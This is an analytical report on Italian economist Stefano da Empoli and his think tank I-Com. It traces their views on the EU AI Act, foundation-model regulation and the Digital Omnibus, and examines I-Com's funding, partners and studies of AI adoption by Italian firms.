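# Stefano da Empoli and I-Com on the EU AI Act

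## Who is Stefano da Empoli, and what is I-Com?

Stefano da Empoli is an Italian economist and the president of I-Com, the Istituto per la Competitività (Institute for Competitiveness), a think tank with offices in Rome and Brussels. Since 2019 he has written and testified about how Europe should regulate artificial intelligence and how ordinary Italian firms could make more use of it. Much of that work relates to the AI Act, the EU law that sets duties for AI based on how risky its use is. He has also taken part in the debate by advising and hosting meetings. He is a different person from Giuliano da Empoli, who wrote the novel *The Wizard of the Kremlin*.

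Da Empoli trained in economics. According to I-Com's *About us* page, he has a master's degree from Coripe, a postgraduate consortium in Piedmont, and an MA from George Mason University in Virginia. He founded I-Com in 2005 with a group of scholars, professionals and managers, and he teaches political economy and economic policy at Roma Tre University. His commentary has appeared in *Il Foglio*, *Il Sole 24 Ore* and the Italian *Huffington Post*, and he has done studies or consulting for the Italian Senate, the OECD and private companies. I-Com lists energy markets, infrastructure services and the governance of institutions as his particular subjects, and he later wrote books on AI.

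Da Empoli has written two books on AI. Bocconi's university press published *Intelligenza artificiale: ultima chiamata* ("Artificial intelligence: last call"), which focuses on the difference between developing AI and adopting it, in October 2019. Egea published *L'economia di ChatGPT*, with a subtitle about separating false fears from real risks, in 2023. MCC Feszt's *Stefano da Empoli* (2024), a speaker profile for a Hungarian festival, announced an English edition of the second book for early 2025.

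### The expert group and the two hearings

Da Empoli's one official role in AI policy began in 2018. That autumn, Italy's Ministry of Economic Development (MISE) invited applications for a group that would help draft a national AI strategy, with a deadline of 15 October (*The Ministry sets up a Group of experts*, 2018). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law across Europe, the group was to have ten seats for firms working in AI, ten for research centres, academics, think tanks and public administrations, and ten for workers, the professions, consumers and civil society. This national group was separate from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had a similar name and existed at the same time.

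MISE's *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2019) lists da Empoli among the thirty Italian experts who met six times between January and May 2019, alongside the computer scientist Rita Cucchiara, the roboticist Giorgio Metta and the theologian Paolo Benanti. The experts wrote as independents, and their text did not bind the government. The group presented its focus on people and sustainable development as a "Copernican revolution" against the usual concern with industrial competitiveness. That is a surprising position for da Empoli, who runs an institute for competitiveness, but the text has thirty authors, so we can learn little about his own views from it and can't safely attribute any single sentence to him.

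MISE's *Strategia Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2019), a draft government strategy that drew on the experts' work, went out for consultation at the end of July 2019. The experts' own proposals appeared in final form only on 2 July 2020, the date da Empoli gave senators three weeks later. The Governo italiano's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026* also dates them to 2020.

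Da Empoli spoke to the senators by video link on 23 July 2020, at a joint sitting of two committees, one for public works and communications and one for industry, trade and tourism (Senato della Repubblica, *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale*, 2020). He was the only witness in the hour-long session. He described himself as one of the ministry's experts and said he would focus on economics, the part he works on most, and say less about the technology. The Commission had published a White Paper on AI that February but had not yet proposed the AI Act, so his remarks on regulation were about an outline.

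His other main hearing was on 6 December 2023, before the Labour Committee of the Chamber of Deputies, Italy's lower house. ChatGPT had been public for a year, and EU negotiators were within days of a deal on the AI Act. The committee had opened an inquiry into AI and work that September. Its final report, the Camera dei deputati's *Sul rapporto tra intelligenza artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2025), lists that day's other witnesses: associations of dubbing directors, actors, dialogue writers and sound technicians, the private pension funds, and the computer scientist Fosca Giannotti. During the inquiry, the committee also heard from Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Google and Amazon, the main trade unions, and the Garante, Italy's data protection authority.

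For that hearing, da Empoli submitted ten pages of written evidence, *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra Intelligenza Artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (da Empoli, 2023). Most of the figures come from surveys by McKinsey, the World Economic Forum and the OECD, and his own judgement appears mainly in the conclusions. The two hearings are the best record of his own views, because at both he spoke or wrote under his own name to people who could question him.

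### How I-Com works

I-Com is a small organisation that produces a lot. *Istituto per la Competitività*, an undated profile from 2017 or later in the directory of the Anna Lindh Foundation, a Euro-Mediterranean civil society network, reports a budget of €1.4 million a year, with more than 400 publications and more than 300 events in the institute's first decade or so. I-Com opened its Brussels office in 2016 and in July 2017 joined the Global Trade and Innovation Policy Alliance, an international network of think tanks. I-Com's *Mission* page describes the alliance as favourable to free trade and to governments that actively support innovation, and as opposed to anti-global populism and to the kind of liberalism that leaves no active role for the state. Da Empoli's own position is roughly the same.

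Da Empoli does not write everything I-Com publishes. Silvia Compagnucci, a lawyer who once worked in the legal service of Italy's communications regulator, is a vice president of the institute and has directed its digital work. Several research fellows also write for it. An unsigned I-Com paper shows what the institute was willing to publish, but it is weaker evidence of the views of da Empoli, its president, than a speech he gave.

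I-Com typically takes public statistics, ranks countries or regions, and bases a policy recommendation on the gaps. At the Senate hearing, da Empoli presented an index of "preparedness for AI" that I-Com had built for the 28 countries then in the EU. Italy came 13th, although it had just slipped from 24th to 25th in the Commission's own Digital Economy and Society Index. Italy ranked higher in I-Com's index because that index leaned towards the adoption of particular technologies, for which Eurostat had data. Italy was close to the European average on adoption but far behind on skills. Da Empoli didn't make much of the better ranking. He compared it to Trilussa's chicken, a reference to the Roman poet's joke that if one man eats two chickens and another eats none, they have eaten one each on average.

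He also presented I-Com's statistical study of Italian firms. It covered four technologies related to AI (cloud computing, big-data analysis and two kinds of business management software) because neither Eurostat nor ISTAT, the Italian statistics office, had a precise measure of AI itself. For each one, firms that used it were more likely to be in a higher revenue class than firms that did not, after controlling for sector, region and size. Da Empoli called the margins very significant. The result is equally compatible with technology raising revenue and with firms that already sell more having more to spend on software, and controls of this kind cannot separate the two explanations.

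Similar work goes on with partners abroad. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, lists a September 2023 index under his name on its profile page, *Stefano da Empoli*. The index compares 121 regions in Europe and the United States.

Events are the other half of I-Com's work. An I-Com brochure lists conferences, seminars and book presentations alongside research, policy papers, newspaper articles, consultancy and training. I-Com's *Policy Breakfast on The impact of AI on EU competitiveness* describes one such event, held on 2 July 2025. Microsoft co-organised it and supplied the opening speaker. Da Empoli presented a study of Italy's computing power, cloud market and AI adoption that I-Com had produced for the event. A head of unit from the European Commission gave the keynote speech, and the discussants were an Italian member of the European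 Parliament, a diplomat from Italy's mission to the EU and a lobbyist for start-ups. The event put the study before an official who works on AI policy and a legislator who votes on it, and a company that sells AI took part.

### Money and partners

Private memberships, sponsorships and consultancy fund I-Com's work, according to the Anna Lindh Foundation profile. Each supporting member has a seat in the assembly, alongside the founders. The assembly approves the annual budget and the plan of activities proposed by the board, which da Empoli chairs. I-Com promises "absolute independence from political parties", but the promise does not extend to companies, and I-Com says in the same text that it may act on its own initiative or at the request of partners.

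The fullest dated list of I-Com's partners comes from a critic, Tobacco Tactics, a website that tracks the tobacco industry's influence. Its entry *Institute for Competitiveness (I-Com)* gives the names shown on I-Com's site on 14 October 2020, including Amazon, Google, Huawei, Qualcomm, the energy company Enel, the drug makers Johnson & Johnson and MSD, and the EU office of British American Tobacco. The tobacco company was gone from I-Com's list by 3 November, so the 2020 names don't show who funds I-Com today. More recent partners are named for individual projects. Microsoft was the partner for the July 2025 breakfast. In May of that year, I-Com (2025) announced Energ-IA, a project on the electricity demand of data centres, with Amazon's cloud business AWS, the energy company Edison, the bank ING, the grid operator Terna and the state energy services company GSE. The project began with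 a closed-door round table at I-Com's Rome office.

The most uncomfortable part of I-Com's record is its work on tobacco policy in 2020, when British American Tobacco was a partner. That year I-Com took part in the Commission's consultation on its cancer plan and argued for "harm reduction", meaning that smokers should have access to less dangerous nicotine products. In September it held a round table with members of the European Parliament, and afterwards it recommended wider availability of smokeless tobacco. Tobacco Tactics describes think tanks as one of the industry's routes for indirect lobbying. These events fit that description, but they do not prove that the company bought the recommendation. Harm reduction also has advocates in public health, and a former director of the anti-smoking charity ASH spoke at I-Com's event.

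The same caution applies to AI, where the interests are larger. At the Senate hearing, da Empoli welcomed the idea of a European cloud, provided that small firms did not end up paying more or getting worse service than they already did with non-European suppliers. Amazon and Google, two of the biggest such suppliers, were on I-Com's list of partners that October. His advice suited them as well as small firms that buy cloud services. Whether it was good advice depends on prices and quality, which anyone can measure without knowing who funds I-Com.

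Funding is more likely to affect I-Com's choice of subjects and guests than any single figure in its studies. A think tank with technology companies among its members has more reason to study the obstacles to adopting AI than, say, the market power of the companies that sell it. The speakers I-Com named for the July 2025 breakfast included no trade unionist and no consumer group. However, according to I-Com's own account of the event, the participants agreed that many small European firms want to comply with the AI Act and see it as a way to compete with big companies on more equal terms. A company of Microsoft's size would be unlikely to pay to promote that message. The partner list is most useful as a reason to check what a study left out.

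### The AI Act in brief

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, regulates uses of AI according to the harm they could do. It forbids a few practices, such as using AI to infer the emotions of workers or pupils for anything other than medical or safety reasons. It allows high-risk systems under strict conditions. These include systems that sort job applicants, assess students or serve as a safety component of a product. A third group, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, is subject to disclosure rules, and most other uses face few or no new obligations. The *provider*, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, has the heaviest duties. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The *deployer*, the firm or public body that uses the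 system, has lighter duties. Employers, as the Camera dei deputati report notes, must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Most small Italian firms would be subject to the law only as deployers, if at all, though a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's obligations.

The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for models that can serve many different tasks. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while the law was still being negotiated, and Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose AI models before they reached agreement in December 2023. Providers of these models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to include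 any trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. Parliament adopted the text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, 2026). The bans were to apply after six months, the rules for general-purpose AI models after twelve, and most of the rest after two years, with a third year for some high-risk systems. The EU has since amended the law through the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025.

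## What did da Empoli and I-Com want from the AI Act?

Da Empoli supported a European law on AI before the Commission had drafted one. Since then, his complaints have been about its scope and whether firms can tell which duties apply to them. He and I-Com have rarely proposed wording for the AI Act. They have mostly raised concerns about particular provisions, some of which the EU has since settled and others it has left open.

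### The White Paper of 2020

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed both investment, which it called an "ecosystem of excellence", and rules, which it called an "ecosystem of trust". Da Empoli told the senators that July that he agreed completely with this approach. He also approved of keeping the stricter rules for riskier applications. Under the White Paper, an application would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector, such as health care, and its particular use were risky, so software for booking hospital appointments would normally have stayed outside the strict rules.

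Da Empoli objected to the White Paper's provision for exceptional cases, in which an application would be high-risk whatever its sector. In the Senato della Repubblica transcript, he describes these as emergency circumstances in which an application could become high-risk without having been classified that way in advance. He thought this made the rules very ambiguous and asked for a tighter definition. A firm could build and sell a product under light rules and then learn that stricter ones applied.

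The Commission's own examples, recruitment and remote biometric identification, were less open-ended than his description suggests, and both ended up on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Da Empoli got most of what he asked for. The Act has no general exception of this kind, and firms can look up whether the strict rules apply to them. The answer may change, because the list is in an annex that the Commission can amend when the evidence justifies it.

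He also warned that, although products containing AI needed particular care, rules far more intrusive than those for similar products without AI would discourage innovation, especially in small firms. For example, if a control system that learns from data requires an outside assessment and a thick technical file, and a conventional one doesn't, a manufacturer has a reason to avoid AI even where it would work better. Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because a system that learns from data can fail in ways that older product tests don't catch. Da Empoli accepted that there should be a difference but did not say how large it could be before it became excessive.

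Da Empoli thought the White Paper's investment plans did too little for firms that would use AI without developing it. The paper proposed a digital innovation hub specialised in AI for each member state. He wanted larger countries to have local branches that would use existing structures and offer consultancy and training, starting with managers. When a senator asked why Italy should spread its resources this way, da Empoli answered that research needs concentration, but a small firm will only use a training service that is nearby.

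### The February 2023 brief

I-Com prepared an unsigned brief for its event on the draft AI Act on 8 February 2023. *Fine-Tuning the AI Act*, I-Com's short summary of the brief, first asks for clearer definitions, for example of "subliminal technique", a term from the list of banned practices. Under the Commission's draft, the fine for breaking a ban was up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, according to PromethEUs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a joint paper by I-Com and three other southern European think tanks. A company that designs video games or personalised advertising needs to know whether its methods fall under such a ban. I-Com feared that national authorities would answer differently, which would defeat the purpose of having one regulation for the whole EU. The final law still does not define the term, and it extends the same ban to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive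 techniques".

The institute also doubted that the draft put biometric identification in the right risk category. The category determines whether police are banned from using a system or may use it with paperwork and supervision. The negotiators agreed on a ban with exceptions. As da Empoli, Compagnucci and colleagues explained in *Innovare con Intelligenza* (2024), police may identify people in public spaces in real time to search for victims and missing persons, to prevent a definite threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve the use, though in an emergency police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. Member states can also adopt stricter rules, so practice will probably still differ from country to country, as I-Com had feared.

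The brief raised two further questions but, as far as the summary shows, did not answer them. The first was how to treat general-purpose AI. A law that assigns duties according to use is hard to apply to a developer who does not know how customers will use the product. If the developer has no duties, the firm that turns the model into a hiring tool must vouch for something it did not build and cannot fully inspect.

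The other question was about regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which a company tests a new system under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. A start-up gets advice on compliance before it spends all its money on a design that fails. I-Com mentioned both national and cross-border schemes. Cross-border schemes help a firm that wants to sell in several countries and would otherwise have to deal with several regulators. I-Com also pointed out that regulators would need new skills, and a sandbox is not much help if the officials running it don't understand the system.

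### The argument about foundation models

By the autumn of 2023 the main dispute was about the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then usually called foundation models. The PromethEUs network presented its joint paper at I-Com's Brussels office on 14 November, during the negotiations. Steffen Hoernig and André Ilharco of the Institute of Public Policy in Lisbon, not da Empoli, wrote the paper's chapter on the AI Act. They warned that a rigid definition of AI would miss new technology and that a very wide one would invite litigation. I-Com's *PromethEUs publication artificial intelligence opportunities risks and regulations* (2023) highlights two of the chapter's other points, that the law would need regular updates and that leaving penalties to member states could fragment it.

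Da Empoli and his I-Com colleague Maria Rosaria Della Porta wrote the chapter on generative AI, which is mostly about markets and productivity. They listed disinformation, privacy, identity theft and copyright among the risks, which they thought could be manageable if the EU adapted its existing rules. In their summary of the chapter, they did not specify which rules to change.

His fullest argument on foundation models is in Bocconi University's *AI?*, an undated interview about his book on ChatGPT that seems to come from late 2023. He began with the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become standards elsewhere. Many people had expected the AI Act to repeat the success of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, simply by coming first. He said generative AI had changed that, because the draft regulated uses of AI and made no provision for the models underneath. A model like GPT-4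 can be used for any activity, whether or not the Act treats that activity as high-risk. Other countries, above all the United States, were choosing different tools, such as talks with companies and executive orders, and promoting this approach through the G7. He argued that if the EU regulated the models too rigidly, it would slow innovation and hurt its own companies in international markets.

The argument is weakest in moving from the second step to the last. The fact that one model serves many purposes is a reason not to treat every model as high-risk, but it is also a reason to put some duties on the developer, because a fault in the model passes to every firm that builds on it. Nearly all the small Italian firms da Empoli cares most about build on models that others developed. They gain if the developer has to test and document the model once, since they could not do it themselves.

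The contrast with the United States was also less sharp than da Empoli made it. Hoernig and Ilharco quote the White House's description of President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of models that posed serious risks to national security or public health to notify the government and share their safety test results. They conclude that the order brought the United States closer to the EU. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so da Empoli's point about lighter foreign rules looks stronger now than it was at the time.

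The French, German and Italian governments took a similar position that November. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would have to publish information about each model but would face no sanctions at first. The AI Act would regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. Brando Benifei, an Italian centre-left politician and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the law, replied that voluntary codes were not enough and that the most powerful models needed binding rules.

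Da Empoli's reasoning is close to that of the three governments, but he is not known to have endorsed their paper. In the interview he objected to rules that were "too rigid" and did not mention a code of conduct or name any duty he would have removed. His argument is therefore compatible with a fairly wide range of laws, possibly including the one that passed.

### What the negotiators adopted

The December 2023 deal gave Benifei the binding rules he wanted and gave the three governments part of what they wanted on how firms can comply. Until there are harmonised technical standards, providers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice to show compliance. Providers of models under a free and open licence generally need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

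The threshold for the heavier duties is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), counting all the arithmetic done during training. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would reach it after about 116 days of running continuously. In their March 2024 paper, da Empoli and colleagues explained FLOPs as operations *per second*, which measures a computer's speed. The abbreviations are almost the same, but the mistake changes the meaning of the rule. A limit on speed would apply to anyone with a fast enough computer, however briefly they used it, whereas the actual threshold applies to very large training runs, which few European companies can afford. This limits the direct damage that the heavier rules could do to European developers, although firms that buy from the big providers may still face higher prices or later releases.

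Compute is a crude proxy for risk, since a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. In 2020 da Empoli had asked for clear rules, and the compute threshold is one. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

The March 2024 paper mostly describes the law. In its conclusions, da Empoli and his six co-authors expected the regulation to give firms legal certainty and protect fundamental rights, but worried about the speed of technological change. Their example was generative AI, which the 2021 proposal had left out. They also thought regulation could work only if private companies were involved, and gave several voluntary schemes as examples, including principles published by Microsoft and an alliance for open AI led by IBM and Meta.

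Their concrete proposals were about helping firms, and none of them would have amended the AI Act:

- a voucher for small firms to buy advice from accredited consultants, beginning with a comparison of their technology with that of the best competitors in their sector;
- tax credits for training staff in AI, for firms of any size;
- free online courses from an academy under the auspices of the G7, which Italy chaired that year.

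Under their voucher proposal, firms would pay perhaps 10% or 20% of the cost, so that they took the exercise seriously. They would then be ineligible for another voucher for a couple of years, so that other firms could have a turn.

The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its availability in the EU and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The three governments had proposed an approach without sanctions. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether da Empoli was right about innovation.

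### The Digital Omnibus

In February 2026, three months after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, da Empoli returned to the AI Act in *The Digital Omnibus*, written with Alessio Caramitti, a research fellow at I-Com. The paper reported broad support for three of the package's measures: a single place to report cyber incidents, consent to cookies through the browser, and a better fit between the GDPR and the older ePrivacy rules. Da Empoli and Caramitti clearly agreed about the first. They called it a clear inefficiency that a single incident can oblige a company to notify different authorities under four EU laws, with deadlines ranging from 24 to 72 hours.

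They were more careful about the rest of the package. They wrote that some of the cost of data protection is deliberate and hard to separate from waste. Because the package would have a major impact on business and on fundamental rights, they wanted the Commission to carry out a full impact assessment. That would have slowed down a package meant to reduce regulation, although I-Com's president had been warning about overregulation since 2020. They also noted an objection to one of the GDPR amendments, which would make it easier to train AI on personal data without consent except where national law requires consent. AI companies might then have to check the law in 27 countries, the sort of fragmentation I-Com had complained about in 2023.

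In the second half of the paper, Caramitti and da Empoli mainly surveyed other people's views, choosing a few from more than 500 responses to the Commission's consultation and from later statements. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called the package deregulation and opposed delaying the high-risk rules. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE supported the delay and wanted to abolish registration and the assessments of fundamental rights. VDMA, which represents machinery makers, complained that the AI Act and EU machinery law regulated the same low-risk industrial systems twice. The EU's data protection authorities accepted some simplification but wanted to keep registration and, where feasible, the original dates. Caramitti and da Empoli did not choose between these positions and ended with open questions, including whether a delay would reduce or increase uncertainty for providers.

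When Caramitti presented the paper in Brussels on 4 February, the guests included Renate Nikolay, deputy head of the Commission's digital department. According to I-Com's *Unpacking the Digital Omnibus*, participants generally agreed on streamlining the rules while keeping strong protection for fundamental rights, a position general enough for nearly everyone in the survey to accept.

The AI part of the package became law less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026. The three measures with broad support were in a separate proposal on data and cybersecurity, so the regulation contains none of them. Parliament and the Council changed the Commission's AI proposal in several places.

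| Subject | Proposal, as described by Caramitti and da Empoli | Final law (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Depends on standards and guidance, with a final deadline of August 2028, or August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI literacy of staff | No binding duty on firms | Firms must support it but need not guarantee any particular level |
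| Registration of systems that providers consider not high-risk | Abolished | Kept, with two fewer items to report |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Wider permission | Permission only where strictly necessary, with safeguards |
| Sandboxes | More national and EU-level schemes | At least one per member state by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly; an optional EU-level scheme |

High-risk systems already on the market before these dates need to comply only if their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

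The fixed dates resolve part of the uncertainty the authors asked about, because firms no longer have to guess when the standards will be ready. But the amendment took effect only six days before the original deadline of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, so companies had spent months preparing for a date that might not hold.

The final law also comes closer to what da Empoli wanted in 2020 for products that contain AI. AI that serves only convenience, performance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery has moved to a part of the Act under which most high-risk requirements must be introduced through the law on machines instead of applying directly. For other products, the Commission can limit duties that overlap with equally protective sector rules. There is no sign that I-Com brought about these changes.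 Machinery makers had lobbied for something stronger, and Caramitti and da Empoli reported that demand without endorsing it.

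## What does he think holds Europe and Italy back in AI?

Da Empoli worries about overregulation but doesn't consider it the main reason Europe lags in AI. In his 2019 book, *Intelligenza artificiale: ultima chiamata*, he argued that developing AI and adopting it are separate problems that need different policies. Most of his advice to Italian governments follows from that distinction.

### Development and adoption

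Da Empoli describes AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that every part of the economy can use, like electricity. Development means researching and producing AI systems. In the 2020 Senato della Repubblica transcript, he says that only a very limited share of firms will ever do this, even if Italy does well. Adoption means using AI, which in theory every firm in the country can do, including the many tiny ones.

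He thought Italy could not compete alone with the United States or China in developing AI, so he wanted European countries to concentrate their efforts on large joint projects. He thought help with adopting AI had to be spread widely enough to reach the smallest firms, which he expected to struggle most.

His investment figures came from Stanford University's annual report on AI. In 2018, private investment in AI was $18.7 billion in the United States, $14.35 billion in China and $1.255 billion in the five largest European countries together. The American figure was about 15 times the European one, and according to him the United Kingdom accounted for nearly all of the European money. Of 41 AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion in 2019, 18 were American, 17 Chinese and one European.

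The American lead has since grown. Stanford's 2025 edition put private investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. The two editions may use slightly different methods, but that could not explain a change of that size.

Da Empoli told the senators that Europe led the world in AI publications and top scientists, though many of those scientists were leaving for the United States and, increasingly, Asia. In the Bocconi University interview, he said the EU had not made up for the missing money because national governments fiercely defend their control of industrial policy, so Brussels finds it easier to write rules. If he is right, Europe's many rules and low investment partly share a cause, and cutting the rules would not provide the missing money.

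Later estimates support his emphasis on adoption. In a 2026 Bank of Italy paper, *L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Bellomarini, Bertolotti and colleagues explain that economists commonly estimate AI's long-run effect on productivity by multiplying four numbers: the share of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks where using it is profitable, the saving on each task, and the weight of labour in the activities concerned. Daron Acemoglu's assumptions give 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7% over ten years, which is 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use higher values for the first three numbers and get 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times as much.

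About half of the difference comes from the first number, which is a guess about the technology. Policy can influence the second and third, because they depend partly on what firms know and what suppliers offer them. An OECD study that extends this method estimates that Italy's labour productivity would gain 0.19 points a year if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and 0.89 points if it spreads as quickly and widely as mobile phones did.

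### His proposals for Italy

To strengthen AI development, da Empoli supported a national AI institute, which the ministry's experts had proposed and he had already backed in his book. He also wanted digital innovation hubs to open local branches to encourage adoption, as he had recommended to the Commission.

He also wanted every degree course to include some AI. He argued that lawyers, doctors and journalists would all work with the technology and would need to know how to question a machine and interpret its answers. He thought rigid university curricula were a bigger obstacle to this than cost. When a senator asked how much it would cost to close Italy's skills gap, he said I-Com had made no estimate and that any figure could easily be too high or too low.

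In 2020 da Empoli attributed much of Italian firms' use of new technology to Industria 4.0, a government programme that encouraged investment in it. He said that Italian firms had innovated mainly by buying machinery since the Second World War and now bought software too, so the state should make both easier to acquire.

By 2023 he was giving more attention to what happens before a firm buys anything. He ended *L'economia di ChatGPT* by proposing public money to help firms assess their technology and measure how far they were behind the best in their sector. The 2024 voucher for small firms developed the same idea in more detail. He was fairly optimistic about these firms, because generative AI needs little investment and a family business with few decision-makers can change course quickly. When the Bocconi interviewer objected that ageing owners and weak management had often blocked change,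 he agreed and said this was why he had made the proposal.

The evidence favours the later approach. Bellomarini and colleagues cite research by Fabiano Schivardi and Tom Schmitz on the previous wave of digital technology. In Schivardi and Schmitz's model, differences in how well firms adopted and used that technology account for 35% of Italy's productivity gap with Germany between 1995 and 2008. In their simulations, subsidies for technology or education did not do enough to close the gap, and only policies that dealt directly with poor management worked. A voucher that pays an adviser to examine how a firm operates is closer to such a policy than a discount on software, although one visit from a consultant won't fix poor management.

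Da Empoli has since co-written a guide for companies, *Intelligenza artificiale e competitività* (2025), with Luca Gatto, a senior manager at SACE, Italy's export credit agency. It takes managers through AI adoption in eight steps. Rusconi interviewed them both in *Artificial Intelligence in Italian SMEs, the challenge of skills and governance*, and reports their answers jointly. They said the most common mistake is to think technology is the crucial issue, when organisation and training matter much more. They advised starting with a few projects whose results the firm can measure.

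### The 2024 strategy and the 2025 law

Da Empoli presented *L'economia di ChatGPT* at an event in January 2024. According to I-Com's summary of the event, one of the book's arguments was that Italy still had no real AI strategy and needed one with broad horizons and a specific budget. Italy already had strategy documents, including the 2019 draft that drew on the work of da Empoli's expert group, so the complaint was presumably about money and ambition.

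Later that year the government published a new strategy, the *Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024-2026* (2024), from AgID, the state's digital agency. It has separate parts on research, public administration, enterprises and training, and so separates research from enterprises much as da Empoli does. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the strategy lists seven priority areas, including health, education, finance and "made in Italy" industry, which ranges from manufacturing to tourism. Seven is a lot for a country whose problem, in da Empoli's view, is too little money. The strategy covers only three years and has no chapter on funding.

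Italy then passed Law 132 of 23 September 2025, becoming the first EU country with a general law on AI, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025). Article 5 of *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) covers AI as a support for micro, small and medium-sized firms. The largest sum is for development, with the state allowed to invest up to €1 billion in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecommunications. Federico Mollicone, a deputy from the governing Fratelli d'Italia party, says in I-Com's *L'impresa dell'IA* (2025) that the bill also requires a committee of ministers to approve a national AI strategy at least every two years and gives tax relief to researchers who return to Italy to study AI.

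Deputati PD, the opposition Democratic Party's group in the lower house, voted against the bill and said it lacked adequate resources and was essentially budget-neutral. The €1 billion is consistent with this criticism because it is for buying shares through a public venture capital fund, not for new spending on training or advice. In *Arriva la legge italiana per l'IA*, Manuelli (2025) also warned that firms and public bodies might never apply the law without dedicated funds, and proposed using part of the defence budget for a national AI plan.

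Neither da Empoli nor I-Com is known to have given a verdict on the strategy or on the law as passed. Judged by what da Empoli asked for in 2024, the law improves the time horizon, because Italy must now keep renewing its strategy. It does much less about the budget for the small firms that concern him most.

### I-Com's figures on Italian firms

I-Com published two studies in the summer of 2025, and da Empoli presented the July study at the breakfast co-organised by Microsoft. According to I-Com's *The impact of AI on EU competitiveness, investments and sustainability*, Italy did well on supercomputers and cloud computing, but only 8.2% of its firms used AI, compared with 13.48% across the EU. Only three member states had a lower rate. The Italian figure is for 2024 and covers firms with at least ten employees. The rate was 5.0% a year earlier, according to Istat's *Un terzo delle grandi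 imprese utilizza tecnologie di Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025).

Adoption has since risen quickly. Rusconi's interview gives an Italian rate of 16.4% for 2025, and Bellomarini and colleagues put the gap with the EU average at four percentage points. The gap between small and large firms is wider. Caramitti and da Empoli reproduce Eurostat figures for 2025 showing that 16% of small and medium-sized Italian firms used AI, compared with 53% of large ones. The EU figures were 19% and 55%.

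A firm counts as a user in these statistics even if it uses AI very little. In the Bank of Italy's survey of firms with at least 20 workers, 32% used AI at the start of 2026 but only 5% used it intensively. A 2025 version of the survey also covered Germany and Spain. Intensive use of generative AI was below 4% in all three countries, and Germany and Spain had higher totals because more of their firms were experimenting with it or using it in a limited way. Italy's lag behind Germany in adoption may therefore matter less than it appears to, at least so far.

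I-Com's other study, *L'impresa dell'IA*, came out on 17 June 2025. The institute produced it with TeamSystem, an Italian business software company, and presented it at the Chamber of Deputies. The researchers used Istat data on about 18,000 firms with at least ten employees. They found that firms using AI had 12% more revenue than non-users of similar size in the same sector and area. The gain came on top of the benefits of other digital technologies.

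Like I-Com's 2020 study of cloud computing and business software, this one cannot show that the technology raised revenue. Better-managed firms may both sell more and try AI sooner, which would produce a revenue gap even if AI contributed nothing.

I-Com then used the result to claim that if 60% of Italy's 246,000 firms with more than ten employees adopted AI by 2030, their revenue would rise by about €1,299 billion. For that to be a 12% gain in a single year, the new adopters would need existing sales of about €10.8 trillion, roughly five times Italy's GDP. I-Com seems to have multiplied the number of new adopters by an average that Mollicone cited when he said adopters had earned over €10 million more than other firms. Raising adoption from 8.2% to 60% would add about 127,000 firms, and at €10.2 million each they would produce almost exactly I-Com's total. But large companies must raise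 that average considerably, and a firm with 15 employees will not gain €10 million by adopting AI. The estimate might be defensible as a total over several years, but I-Com did not present it that way, and it should not guide policy.

Bellomarini and colleagues ran a better test of the effect on revenue. They followed about 900 Italian firms from 2022 to 2026 and compared the change in revenue per worker after a firm adopted AI with the change over the same period in similar firms that had not yet adopted it. Because the test compares changes rather than levels of revenue per worker, lasting differences between firms, such as better management, matter much less. The researchers found no systematic effect on revenue per worker, employment or investment.

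AI may still help these firms later, because few had used it for long and the cost of reorganising work often comes before the benefit. The authors also warn that fast-growing firms may adopt AI first. That would make AI look more effective than it is, so it cannot explain why the authors found no effect. In the same survey, 70% of AI users said it had not yet changed their labour productivity, while half of firms expected an improvement within three years.

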